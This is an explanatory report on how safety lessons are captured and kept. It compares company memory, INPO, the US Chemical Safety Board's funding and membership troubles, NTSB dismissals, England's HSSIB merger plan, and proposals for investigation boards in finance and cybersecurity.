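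Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania repeatedly in the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends partly on having the regulator behind it. INPO did not end the trouble at Davis-Besse either. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining, although in 1988 the NRC had warned all such plants about boric acid corrosion.

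American reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and owners make more money when their plants run without interruption.

Other industries have had less success with this kind of body. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, found that control by powerful members limited what the New York Clearing House Association could do. Manhattan's commercial banks used the association to try to keep order in their own market between 1853 and 1913. Banks compete for the same customers, and a strong bank may gain when a weak one fails, so banks have less reason to share their lessons honestly than the nuclear utilities had.

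### What only the company knows

Company memory also has advantages. Experienced staff know a great deal that never gets into a report and so rarely reaches an outside archive, such as the sound a pump makes before it fails. They teach it to colleagues on the job. Managers at the airline that traced two unlike accidents to its own impatience about departures were able to make the connection because they knew how people there worked. An outsider reading the two reports might have seen only a careless pilot and a careless mechanic.

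Companies can also act faster than boards, as the Norristown light rail operator did when it cut its approach speeds. A board's report may come much later or never, and IATA, the international airline association, warns in *Impact of Delayed or Missing Final Investigation Reports on Flight Safety* that missing reports deprive training, design and regulation of their lessons. Manufacturers also hold the drawings and test results. McDonnell Douglas produced the better lock for the DC-10's cargo door, which investigators could not have fitted themselves.

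But none of these advantages makes a company act. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery had incident reviews, audits and recommendations before an explosion there killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in March 2005. Chemical Processing's *When "Lessons Learned" Never Actually Change Anything* reports that the CSB found repeated failures to act on them and no "reporting and learning culture".

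Even organisations with good reason to be careful can be casual about learning from failure. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) is a case study of a national space research centre, where engineers described mostly informal and inconsistent ways of learning from software failures. This is only one centre, but the researchers chose it because they expected it to be a model.

A good company may also learn something its peers ignore. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to a water deflector on Concorde in 1995, and that Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

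### Where outsiders have the advantage

The table compares the four kinds of organisation on each step. The industry body row is based on INPO, so it shows such a body at its best.

| | Capturing the lesson | Storing it | Finding it again | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Sees nearly everything on its own sites, but may stop at the first cause | In staff, drawings and files, which it can lose through retirements and sales | Easy while somebody remembers | Can fix its own equipment at once, or choose not to |
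| Industry body | Gets reports from all its members | In shared files, closed to the public | Sends warnings and checks on visits | Peer pressure and insurance costs |
| Investigation board | Studies a few accidents in great depth | In public reports that last for decades | Open to anyone who knows to look | Can only recommend and publicise |
| Regulator | Has inspections and industry data, but may overlook its own mistakes | In binding rules, often without the reasons | Operators must know the rules that apply to them | Can order and punish, but often slowly |

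Outside bodies are most clearly better at storing lessons, because public reports and binding rules outlast the companies and people involved. They are also better placed to spot patterns. Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think* quotes Dahlin making the point that regulators can collect data from many organisations and identify patterns none of them could see alone.

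Outside bodies depend heavily on firms to learn what went wrong. A board can examine wreckage without much help, but it learns about near misses only if somebody reports them, and the Army's helicopter pilots in Washington had not.

Dahlin argues that learning takes opportunity, ability and willingness, and that these multiply, so a firm that lacks any one of them learns nothing. A board's report gives firms an opportunity to learn and perhaps some ability, but it can do little about willingness. Regulators can do more, as the inspection studies show, if they are willing themselves. Carrier Management (2026) describes a derailment that injured 49 people, which the NTSB blamed partly on worn rail that an overworked BNSF inspector had probably missed. After earlier accidents, the board had repeatedly asked the Federal Railroad Administration to regulate inspectors' workloads. The agency said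 it had 102 of the board's recommendations open, some dating from 1998, and was acting or planning to act on more than 70 percent of them. It planned no immediate action on the rest, mostly because it considered them infeasible or thought existing rules could deal with the problem.

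## How easily can governments defund or close an investigation board?

An investigation board needs new funding every year, even though its public reports can last for decades. The CSB costs the US government about $14 million a year and has just over 40 employees, according to TribLive. President Trump has proposed closing it in six budgets across his two terms. Congress has rejected five of those proposals and has not yet decided on the sixth. Even if it stays funded, the board may soon be unable to publish anything, because it also needs members and only the president can nominate them.

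### Six attempts to close the CSB

The first four attempts to defund the Chemical Safety Board came in Trump's first term, and Congress kept funding it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025) reported that the fifth, for fiscal year 2026, set aside about $844,000 to close the agency. For the sixth, the agency had to propose its own abolition, and its *Budget Request FY 2027* proposes $0 for its work.

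The White House argues that the CSB duplicates the EPA and OSHA, and there is some overlap. OSHA and the CSB both investigated a fatal 2022 fire at an Ohio refinery. OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties against BP for breaking its process safety rules. The CSB recommended policies that any refinery could adopt to prevent chemical overflows. Either regulator could hire the CSB's engineers and publish similar reports, but it would then be judging its own rules, which is what the Senate committee wanted to avoid in 1990. In 2024 the CSB asked both regulators to require remote isolation valves. A division of OSHA might well have found it harder to say publicly that OSHA's standard was inadequate.

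The budget office also objects on constitutional grounds. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) quotes its statement that the CSB is "an unconstitutional independent agency" because it infringes the president's right to oversee the executive branch. This is a poor argument for closing the agency. If the president must be able to dismiss its members, a court can strike out the limits on dismissal and leave the agency open, as the Supreme Court did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

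The chemical industry wants to keep the board. The American Chemistry Council, whose members include 3M and ExxonMobil, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep it. Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that companies of all sizes rely on the board's recommendations and that OSHA could not replace it. The United Steelworkers union agreed. The board can't fine companies and its conclusions can't be used in damages suits, which gives companies good reasons to like it. Their support therefore doesn't prove that the board prevents accidents, although they are also best placed to know whether its reports are useful.

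For fiscal year 2026, the House proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and the Senate proposed $14.4 million. They settled on $14 million. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* records votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the CSB, since the same bill funded several large departments. That probably helped the board, because Trump could not have vetoed its funding without vetoing theirs. He signed the bill on 23 January 2026. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) notes that the board received $400,000 less than in each of the two previous years.

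### Longview

The White House proposed closing the CSB for the sixth time less than eight weeks before a tank failure killed 11 people at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026. The tank could hold 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic liquid used to make paper pulp. CSB investigators went to the site, but the agency's funding was guaranteed only until the end of September.

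AP's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) later reported that an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier. Nobody outside the mill can yet learn why the tank stayed in use after that finding, which is the kind of question the CSB exists to answer.

The House Appropriations Committee was about to consider a bill that would again have cut the board's funding to about $8.2 million. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat on the committee who represents Longview, won bipartisan support for an amendment that restored the $14 million (Dake, 2026, *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding*). The committee approved the whole bill on 3 June by 35 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations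 Act*).

This was partly luck, because the figure might not have changed if the tank had failed in another district or in July. The House had also proposed $8.2 million the year before, so that seems to be roughly what it thinks the board is worth when no disaster is in the news.

Neither chamber appears to have voted since then on full-year funding for the CSB, although the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version of the bill on 12 November. The board has relied on stopgap funding in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), the House and Senate each passed a stopgap in the summer to keep agencies' funding at 2026 levels, with some exceptions. The one that became law expires on 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal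 dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027.

### The board's own failings

The CSB has given its critics many grounds for complaint. Its 1990 statute required the board to make firms report accidental releases, but the board put off writing the rule for well over twenty years. It wrote the rule only after Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, sued it and won.

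Members and managers of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) have also fought one another. In January 2015 a divided board voted to drop three unfinished investigations, each more than four years old. Two months later the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned under pressure from both parties in Congress. The EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the CSB, had found that he and other officials used private email for official business. Dropping the investigations was worse for the industry's memory than the email use, because the board never recorded the lessons of those accidents in a final report.

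A new backlog then built up. Trump appointed only one new member in his first term, Katherine Lemos, and from May 2020 the board had a single member. Lemos insisted that she could legally act as a "quorum of one", as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with ‘quorum of one,’ adds staff* reported. PEER's *Understaffed Chemical Safety Board Ripe for Revamp as Probes Lag* says the agency had more than a dozen open investigations, some dating from 2016, and that staff had to take on management work. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker called the situation "purposely created".

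That is plausible for those years, since the White House was trying to close the agency and left four of the five seats empty. It can't be the whole explanation, because the board last had all five members in 2011, and presidents of both parties have left seats vacant since. The damage was reversible. Lemos resigned in 2022, new members took over, and in December 2023 the board announced that it had cleared its entire backlog. Findings published seven years late are still useful, but plants with the same fault have run the same risk in the meantime.

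The EPA Office of Inspector General's latest report on the board, *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026), identifies two problems, the shortage of members and weak information security. The auditors rated the board's security programme at Level 2, which means it has written policies but does not apply them consistently. The White House budget office regards Level 4 as effective. The board had also been without a chief information officer since June 2025. These security weaknesses matter because the board holds witness interviews and companies' plant data.

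### How to stop a board without closing it

The CSB now has two members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, both nominated by President Biden. A third, Catherine Sandoval, left in July 2025. The board still has a quorum, as the inspector general's report shows, although some trade press reports say it doesn't. A quorum is three members, or everyone in office if there are fewer than three. The two members can therefore approve a report if they agree, but the board takes no action if their votes are tied.

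The CSB's position gets much worse if it has fewer than two members. The inspector general states that a single member may approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations, which is stricter than the view Lemos took in 2020. Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* reports that both remaining terms expire in February 2027. The CSB's statute doesn't appear to let members stay on until a successor arrives, as NTSB members can.

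If the president nominates nobody, the CSB could have money in March 2027 but no one with the power to publish a finding. Its investigations usually take between six and 18 months, so the Longview report could easily still be unpublished by then. Congress can't fill the seats by providing more money, because the Senate can confirm only people the president nominates. Leaving the seats empty also requires no vote and attracts much less attention than cutting the budget to zero.

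### The NTSB and the power to dismiss

The NTSB is about ten times the size of the CSB and much better known, and nobody has seriously proposed closing it. But it had shrunk from 445 employees to 416 by September 2025.

In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chairman, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Removals continued in 2026. Under the NTSB's statute, a president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Members of the CSB have the same protection on paper.

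The strength of that protection depends on the Supreme Court. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the court held that Congress could stop a president from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy. Later rulings narrowed this, and in May 2025 the court let Trump's dismissals of members of two other agencies, which deal with labour disputes and civil service appeals, stand while those members sued. The justices thought the government would probably show that the two agencies exercise considerable executive power. That September the court did the same for a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to consider whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

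Members of an investigation board have a better claim to protection from dismissal than those officials. They set no safety standards and impose no fines, so a president who can't dismiss them loses very little control over how the law is enforced. The NTSB also hears pilots' appeals, which weakens its members' claim slightly. But a member who is out of office during a lawsuit can't vote on reports, and the member's term may end before the case does.

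Dismissals could also affect what the remaining members are willing to write, though there is no obvious sign of this so far. Eight months after Brown's removal, the NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its account of the Washington collision. SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* reports that the CSB's last two members opposed the administration's plan to weaken the EPA's chemical accident rule, calling it "a significant step backwards". The White House was trying to abolish their agency at the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because readers would not see a finding that members had quietly left out of a report.

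### What protects a board

A statute protects a board most in the United States, where a president can't repeal it without Congress. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer security failures, was based on a presidential order, not a statute, and the government dismissed all its members in January 2025. A statute gives less protection in Britain because a government with a majority can usually repeal it, and ministers have set out to abolish England's health care investigation body. A statute also doesn't guarantee funding. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) didn't open until eight years after the statute creating it.

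Fixed terms stop a new president from replacing all the board members at once, if the courts enforce them. But the terms expire on known dates, so a hostile president can wait for the seats to become empty.

Industry support has helped the CSB more than its low cost has. Closing the $14 million agency would save almost nothing, but it is so small that few members of Congress have reason to think about it between accidents. The companies and unions that use its reports have kept arguing for it in years without major accidents. Disasters such as Longview also bring it support for a while, but a board that prevented them would lose that support.

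Good management protects a board less than it should. The White House proposed closing the CSB when the board had a backlog, and again after the backlog was gone.

### What closure would destroy

If a board closes, its published reports are the safest part of its work. Companies, libraries and universities have copies, and federal law requires a closing agency to hand its permanent records to a successor or the National Archives. Somebody would still have to keep the reports easy to find, as the Institution of Chemical Engineers did with Kletz's newsletters.

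Unfinished investigations are far more vulnerable to a board's defunding or closure. Investigators at Longview have to examine the tank for cracks and corrosion, review maintenance records, and interview employees and managers. If they stop halfway, a later team can read the files, but it can't interview people while their memories are fresh or examine metal that the owner has since scrapped.

If the CSB closed, its 129 open recommendations would still exist on paper, but they would lose most of their force because nobody would write to the recipients, judge their replies or tell the public who had refused. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’* quotes Sandoval, who spoke at a CSB meeting after leaving the board, calling this follow-up work "really vital". The law requiring the EPA to answer the board within 180 days would remain in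 force, but there would be no board to make new requests.

The CSB's work on remote isolation valves shows some of the value of its staff's expertise. If Congress had accepted Trump's first proposal in 2017, the board would not have existed to connect the 2019 accidents with its older cases, and the American Petroleum Institute would probably not have tightened its guidance in 2026. The earlier reports would still have been available, but someone had to compare them and press for a different answer.

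Expertise can survive a reorganisation if the staff move together. The NTSB began with experienced investigators because it took over the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety staff. By contrast, the White House's 2026 plan for the CSB budgeted only for closing it.

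## What happened when England created an investigation body for health care?

England has had a health care counterpart to the NTSB since 2017, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). It took more than six years to become legally independent, and less than two years later a government review recommended moving its work elsewhere. Ministers included its abolition in a bill in 2026 but dropped the plan in October of that year. The bill would have moved HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects and rates hospitals, care homes and family doctors and can prosecute them.

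### The case for a permanent investigator

Before 2017, a hospital that had seriously harmed a patient usually investigated itself. If a scandal grew large enough, ministers set up an inquiry, which hired its own staff, spent a year or more investigating one place and then disbanded. An inquiry into maternity care at Morecambe Bay, in the north-west of England, reported in March 2015 that better care would probably have saved 11 babies and one mother. Inquiries like this record lessons in detail, but they leave no one in place to check whether hospitals act on them.

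In *Learning from failure* (2014), the safety researchers Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent argued that health care needed a permanent, independent body of trained investigators who could look beyond a single hospital, as aviation already had. A House of Commons committee chaired by Bernard Jenkin called for the same in March 2015. It cited an estimate of 12,000 avoidable hospital deaths a year, and more than 10,000 serious incidents among 1.4 million reports to the National Health Service (NHS). The estimate of deaths was probably too high. It came from a fairly small study that judged about 5 percent of hospital deaths avoidable. A larger study published later in 2015 put the share at 3.6 percent, which would mean about 8,000 deaths. By either estimate, far more people die of avoidable causes in English hospitals in a year than in airline accidents worldwide.

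### A long wait for independence

The UK government agreed, but it began with a branch of the NHS. It set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in April 2016 to investigate up to 30 serious incidents a year, according to its *Gov response to the Report of the JC HSSI Bill*. HSIB started work in 2017 under Keith Conradi, who had run Britain's air accident investigation branch. *HSIB legacy*, published by its successor, HSSIB, lists three organisations that hosted it in turn because of mergers: the Trust Development Authority, NHS Improvement and NHS England. HSIB therefore worked inside the system it investigated, much as the early NTSB worked inside the Department of Transportation.

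HSIB also had no power to make anyone cooperate. A Commons committee said in April 2016 that HSIB needed a law, and the government published a draft in September 2017. The draft included a plan to let NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, offer the same confidentiality when they investigated themselves. Conradi opposed the plan (*HSIB chief rejects plan for trusts to investigate themselves*, in the trade magazine Health Service Journal, or HSJ). He was surely right, because a nurse has little reason to confide in an employer who may also be looking for someone to discipline, and a family would suspect a cover-up. The government dropped the plan (*Government drops proposal for secret trust investigations*, HSJ).

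A bill introduced in 2019 fell because of a general election, according to a Commons debate published on Parallel Parliament (2021). Parliament passed the law as part of the Health and Care Act 2022, and HSSIB opened on 1 October 2023, eight and a half years after the Jenkin committee's report.

From 2018 HSIB also investigated about 1,000 maternity cases a year, mainly stillbirths during labour, deaths of newborn babies and severe brain injuries. This programme went to the CQC rather than HSSIB, and the CQC still hosts it. The regulator therefore already had some experience of running investigations when ministers proposed giving it HSSIB's work as well.

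### What HSSIB can do

HSSIB chooses its own subjects, and its leaders promised at the launch that no topic affecting patients would be "off-limits". It can investigate the NHS, and private hospitals too if the lessons might help NHS patients. The health secretary can also direct it to investigate a particular subject. Its first large series of reports, on mental health wards, followed a minister's request.

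The body's investigators can enter premises, take documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions. Obstructing them is an offence. Their reports must not assign blame or liability, and courts can't normally use them as evidence to decide who was liable.

When HSSIB makes a recommendation, the recipient has to reply in writing by a deadline, explaining what it will do. This is stricter than the American system in one respect, because companies and trade associations don't have to answer the NTSB. But HSSIB can't force a recipient to do what it promised.

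The recommendations often go well beyond the ward where the harm occurred. After a three-year-old died from a coin-shaped battery that nobody knew the child had swallowed, HSIB sent recommendations to the government office for product safety as well as to doctors. In 2021 Britain's standards body published a specification for the design and packaging of such batteries. A hospital investigating the same death might have improved its own emergency department, but it could hardly have changed how manufacturers package batteries.

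HSIB also questioned the NHS's assumption that strong safeguards make certain events, such as operating on the wrong part of the body, wholly preventable. The NHS lists these as "never events". In 2021 HSIB reviewed its investigations of seven kinds of never event and found that the safeguards were often weak, relying on busy people to remember a check. It recommended taking such events off the list until better safeguards existed. A single hospital was unlikely to reach that conclusion, because it would see a member of staff who had missed a check.

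### Who can see what a witness says

The main new protection in the 2022 law was the safe space, which makes it an offence for HSSIB's staff to disclose what they gather in an investigation unless an exception applies. The protection covers interview notes, documents and equipment that HSSIB holds. It doesn't apply to originals held elsewhere, so a family can still get a patient's medical records from the hospital. The hospital also still has a legal duty to tell the family when something has gone wrong.

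HSSIB may disclose protected material if it needs to for an investigation, if the material concerns certain offences, or if there is a serious and continuing risk to safety. Anyone else who wants the material disclosed has to apply to the High Court, where a judge weighs the interests of justice against the chance that disclosure will deter future witnesses or make care less safe.

British courts had already used a similar test in aviation. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people on the ground, the police asked for material held by the air accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court released cockpit camera footage but refused to release what the pilot had told investigators. This distinction is sensible because the camera would have recorded the flight regardless of the law, but the pilot might have said much less if he had expected the police to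 read his statements.

The original bill let coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, require HSSIB to disclose its material without going to the High Court. Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill* (2022) records a House of Lords debate on an amendment to remove this exception for coroners. One peer warned that doctors and other staff would find it difficult to speak if others could invade the safe space. Parliament removed the exception, and coroners now have to apply to the High Court like anyone else.

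PHSO's *Briefing for Peers on the Health and Care Bill* supported creating HSSIB but asked that the health service ombudsman, who handles patients' unresolved complaints, have access to its information. Parliament refused. The request was reasonable, since a bereaved family's complaint may depend on something a witness told only HSSIB. But a safe space open to every official with a good reason would give little reassurance to a nurse deciding what to say.

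The General Medical Council, which can strike doctors off the register, backed the safe space too. In a statement quoted in the UK government's *Health and Care Bill*, it called the idea consistent with its guidance on learning from mistakes. Its support carries some weight because the law also keeps protected material from the council.

### Why hospitals are harder than aircraft

The NTSB can look at every air accident, at least briefly, but HSIB's target of 30 investigations a year covered fewer than one in 300 of the serious incidents that the Jenkin committee counted. HSSIB therefore has to choose cases that represent many others, and if it chooses badly, it may miss a pattern that nobody else investigates.

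Causes are also harder to isolate in health care than in aviation. Patients who die in hospital were usually already ill, whereas an airliner that crashes was almost always fit to fly that morning. A patient may have passed through an ambulance, an emergency department and two wards, where staff used different computer systems, and any of these might have contributed slightly to the death. There may be no single fault like the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines door plug, and investigators may end up recommending more staff or better communication, which managers already knew they needed.

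Fixing problems is difficult too. The NHS has national safety alerts, its nearest equivalent to airworthiness directives, and the CQC can check whether hospitals have complied. The alerts work well for a defective pump or a confusing label, which is the same in every hospital, but much less well for a crowded emergency department, where the remedy depends on the building, the staff and whether other wards have free beds.

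The biggest difference from aviation may be the number of organisations giving instructions. *Patient safety regulation in the NHS* (Oikonomou et al., 2019) counted more than 126 organisations with some regulatory influence over NHS providers. An American airline hears mainly from the FAA, with the NTSB commenting from outside. A hospital manager has to work out which request matters most among those from the CQC, NHS England, the medicines regulator, royal colleges, coroners, inquiries and others.

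### Too many recommendations

HSSIB had itself described this problem before the government used it to argue for abolishing the body. Its 2024 report *Recommendations but no action* found that organisations wrote overlapping recommendations, seldom worked out what they would cost and often didn't check whether anyone had carried them out. A manager with several hundred open requests and no extra money can't treat all of them as urgent. This is probably one reason health care organisations forget good lessons, which are easily lost in a long list of recommendations.

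The same complaint applies to HSSIB. There doesn't appear to be a long-run figure for how many of its recommendations recipients carried out, to compare with the NTSB's 80 percent. The written replies it requires record what recipients promise to do, but a health department can comply with the law by replying and then doing nothing.

Nobody can show that HSSIB has reduced harm to patients. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB)* (2022), an official impact assessment, put the new body's net value at minus £51.6 million, presumably because the department could count the cost in pounds but not the harm prevented. If that figure covers the usual ten years for such assessments, it amounts to roughly £6 million a year. The NHS in England paid about £2.8 billion for clinical negligence in 2023–24, so HSSIB would cover its cost if it prevented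 about one five-hundredth of that spending. Such a small reduction seems achievable, but that doesn't show that HSSIB has achieved it.

### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

In July 2025 Penny Dash, a doctor and health service manager, published a review of patient safety for the government. She recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC. The government accepted this and put it into the Health Bill, which would also abolish NHS England, the body that runs the health service.

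In *Health Bill*, a fact sheet published in May 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care argued for putting investigators inside the regulator. It said that bodies overlapped and that investigations produced many recommendations "without resulting in tangible improvements". The department argued that the move would make it clearer who did what, and that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from the organisation that inspects them.

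That last point is the government's strongest, because boards are weakest at getting anybody to act. An inspector who knew about an HSSIB recommendation could ask to see what the hospital had done about it. But the CQC could do this without owning HSSIB, by reading its reports. HSSIB also directs many of its recommendations at national bodies, and the CQC doesn't inspect NHS England, the health department or battery makers. Some recommendations have gone to the CQC itself, and after the move HSSIB's investigators would have had to address those to their own employer.

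The argument about numbers is even weaker, because HSSIB and its predecessor produced only a small share of the recommendations, and moving their staff to another office would not have stopped coroners, inquiries and royal colleges from writing more. The department had a separate, better idea for dealing with the volume: have the National Quality Board, a group of senior health officials, pick out the most important recommendations and follow them up.

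The department did try to protect the safe space. Investigators would have formed a separate unit, and the law would have barred them from showing protected material to other CQC staff unless an exception applied. They would have kept their powers to enter premises and demand evidence.

But Dash's 2024 review of the CQC had found that it inspected too little and had left about one in five of the places it regulates without a rating. Wes Streeting, the health secretary at the time, had called the CQC unfit for purpose. The government was asking Parliament to abolish HSSIB, but its fact sheet promised to transfer HSSIB's functions only once ministers were satisfied that the CQC had improved.

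### What the critics said

HSSIB was careful in its public response when the government announced the bill on 13 May 2026. HSSIB (2026) said its focus was on keeping investigation separate from the CQC's regulatory work, and called that separation central to preserving the trust of patients, families and staff. This was about as far as a public body could go in criticising a plan by the department that funds it.

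Others criticised the merger more bluntly. Macrae, who had made the case for an independent investigator in 2014, warned in August 2025 that the NHS was losing its ability to investigate safety across the whole system. Jenkin said the merger would "destroy" the body's independence. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) lists both among the objectors, along with a cross-party group of MPs. In May, members of the charity's network of more than 2,000 people who work in patient safety discussed the plan. They doubted that staff would speak as openly to investigators inside the CQC, even if the legal protection stayed the same.

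This objection is stronger than it may sound, because a safe space works only if people believe in it, and few nurses will read the schedule to the act. They would see the name of the organisation that can prosecute their hospital. The same bill gave the CQC five years after an offence to bring a case, up from three. There were good reasons for that too, since complicated cases were running out of time and families were losing their chance of justice. But the longer limit would have made the CQC a more effective prosecutor just as it was asking witnesses to confide in it.

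The maternity programme is a counterexample, because the CQC has hosted it since 2023 with no sign that staff have stopped cooperating. But it lacks HSSIB's statutory safe space and investigates individual cases of specified types, so it is only a partial test of what ministers had in mind.

The Commons health committee took evidence on 20 May from witnesses including Macrae, HSSIB's interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth, and Jeremy Hunt, who had been health secretary when HSIB began. In an earlier session that day, recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Stuart Hoddinott of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the wider reorganisation's planned 50 percent cut in staff "enormous" and warned that relying on voluntary redundancy could drive out good people. He was particularly worried about NHS England's data and digital teams. NHS England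 also runs the national system for reporting patient safety incidents, so losing those staff could damage the NHS's memory as much as losing HSSIB, with much less public argument.

MPs raised the conflict between enforcing rules and investigating failures when they first debated the bill on 1 June, according to Patient Safety Learning. On 7 July a committee examined the clause abolishing HSSIB. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* includes an amendment to create an oversight committee operationally independent of the CQC, and a new clause requiring ministers to fund investigations adequately. These would have made the merger safer, but they also amounted to rebuilding much of HSSIB inside the regulator, which calls into question the need to close it.

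### The government changes its mind

The bill still included the abolition of HSSIB when it went to the House of Lords on 9 September. The government dropped the plan in the week of 22 October. On 22 October, the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to refer to "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation". Six days later, Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026) reported that the new health secretary would also keep Healthwatch England, which represents patients and had been due to be abolished in the same reorganisation.

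The change of minister probably helped, since Cooper could abandon the plan without admitting a mistake of her own. The number of objectors probably helped too, including some who had worked to create the body and knew what the merger would undo. The government had a majority in the Commons and could very likely have forced the clause through.

Peers were still examining the bill in committee in late November. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) lists a seventh set of amendments for that stage, dated 24 November. Both houses must agree on the final text before the bill becomes law, and HSSIB keeps its powers under the 2022 act in the meantime.

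HSSIB had spent 15 months expecting to close. Benneyworth was its interim chief executive when it opened in October 2023 and still had that title in May 2026. There may be other reasons for this, but it can't be easy to recruit a permanent leader, or experienced investigators, for an organisation that ministers plan to abolish. Hospital managers still receive recommendations from dozens of bodies, and keeping HSSIB doesn't reduce that number.

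## What became of proposals for investigation boards in finance and cybersecurity?

Reformers have long wanted an equivalent of the NTSB for finance and cybersecurity, but finance never got one and cybersecurity had one for less than four years. According to the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, the first call for a cyber version came in 1991. Failures in both fields are expensive but leave very little physical evidence. A collapsed fund leaves accounts, emails and former employees who blame one another, and a hacked company leaves computer logs if it kept any.

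### A safety board for markets

The best-known proposal for an investigation board in finance comes from Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Sifting Through the Wreckage*, Getmansky, Lo and Mei (2004) studied 1,765 hedge funds (lightly regulated private investment funds) that had become inactive since 1994. The paper ends with an early version of the proposal, addressed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

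In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Lo (2008) asked Congress to create a "Capital Markets Safety Board" in *Hedge Funds, Systemic Risk, and the Financial Crisis of 2007–2008*. Accountants, lawyers and financial engineers would examine every failed financial institution and publish a report with recommendations. Roughly 170 of the hedge funds in the 2004 study disappeared each year, almost as many cases as the CSB has taken on in its whole history. Many of the funds presumably closed without hurting anyone except their investors, so a board would have had to choose which failures to investigate.

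Lo wanted the board to be permanent because of how several agencies investigated the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. They wrote a joint report, but the people involved had not investigated anything together before, and no agency was in charge. A standing team would get better with each case and notice what the cases had in common.

Lo gave the board a second job, collecting confidential data from hedge funds and other lightly regulated firms and mapping who owed money to whom. The National Academies' *Technical Capabilities Necessary for Regulation of Systemic Financial Risk* (2010) lists the two jobs together, as an equivalent of the NTSB "or National Weather Service". They are quite different, since a board can explain a past crisis without forecasting the next one. Lo's argument about cost relies on the forecasting. He conceded that Wall Street salaries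 would make good staff expensive, but argued that a board with a proper map would have foreseen the effects of Lehman's collapse, and that the savings would have funded the board for half a century. That is optimistic, given that the FAA had years of data on close encounters over the Potomac and still didn't foresee the collision.

In *The National Transportation Safety Board*, Fielding, Lo and Yang (2011) found that the NTSB's recommendations had been "remarkably effective" in reducing deaths, provided that regulators and industry adopted them. They noted that the board managed with about 400 employees because it could call on a much wider network of outside experts, and that it reached definitive answers by letting interested parties help with the technical work. They recommended that other industries, including finance, study how it is organised.

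The party system, which lets a valve manufacturer help to investigate a derailment and learn about its valve, would be hard to copy in finance. A bank that helps to investigate a rival's collapse may learn what the rival still has to sell, and could trade on that information.

The idea had some support among former financial regulators. One wrote in Futures Industry Magazine (2009) that it deserved "serious consideration" because lessons needed to become a permanent part of market practice.

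### What Congress built instead

In 2009 Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a temporary body with ten members, the power to subpoena witnesses, and about eighteen months to do its work. It interviewed more than 700 people, held 19 days of public hearings, and gave three different explanations of the crisis in its January 2011 report.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's six Democrats and four Republicans split along party lines, according to PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Divided Over Causes, Culprits Behind Meltdown*. The majority report called the crisis avoidable and blamed causes including failures of regulation and corporate governance, reckless borrowing and unprepared policymakers. Three of the Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, which listed ten essential causes and gave more weight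 to a worldwide credit bubble. The fourth, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed government housing policy. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complained that his colleagues had produced a narrative rather than an account of what caused the crisis.

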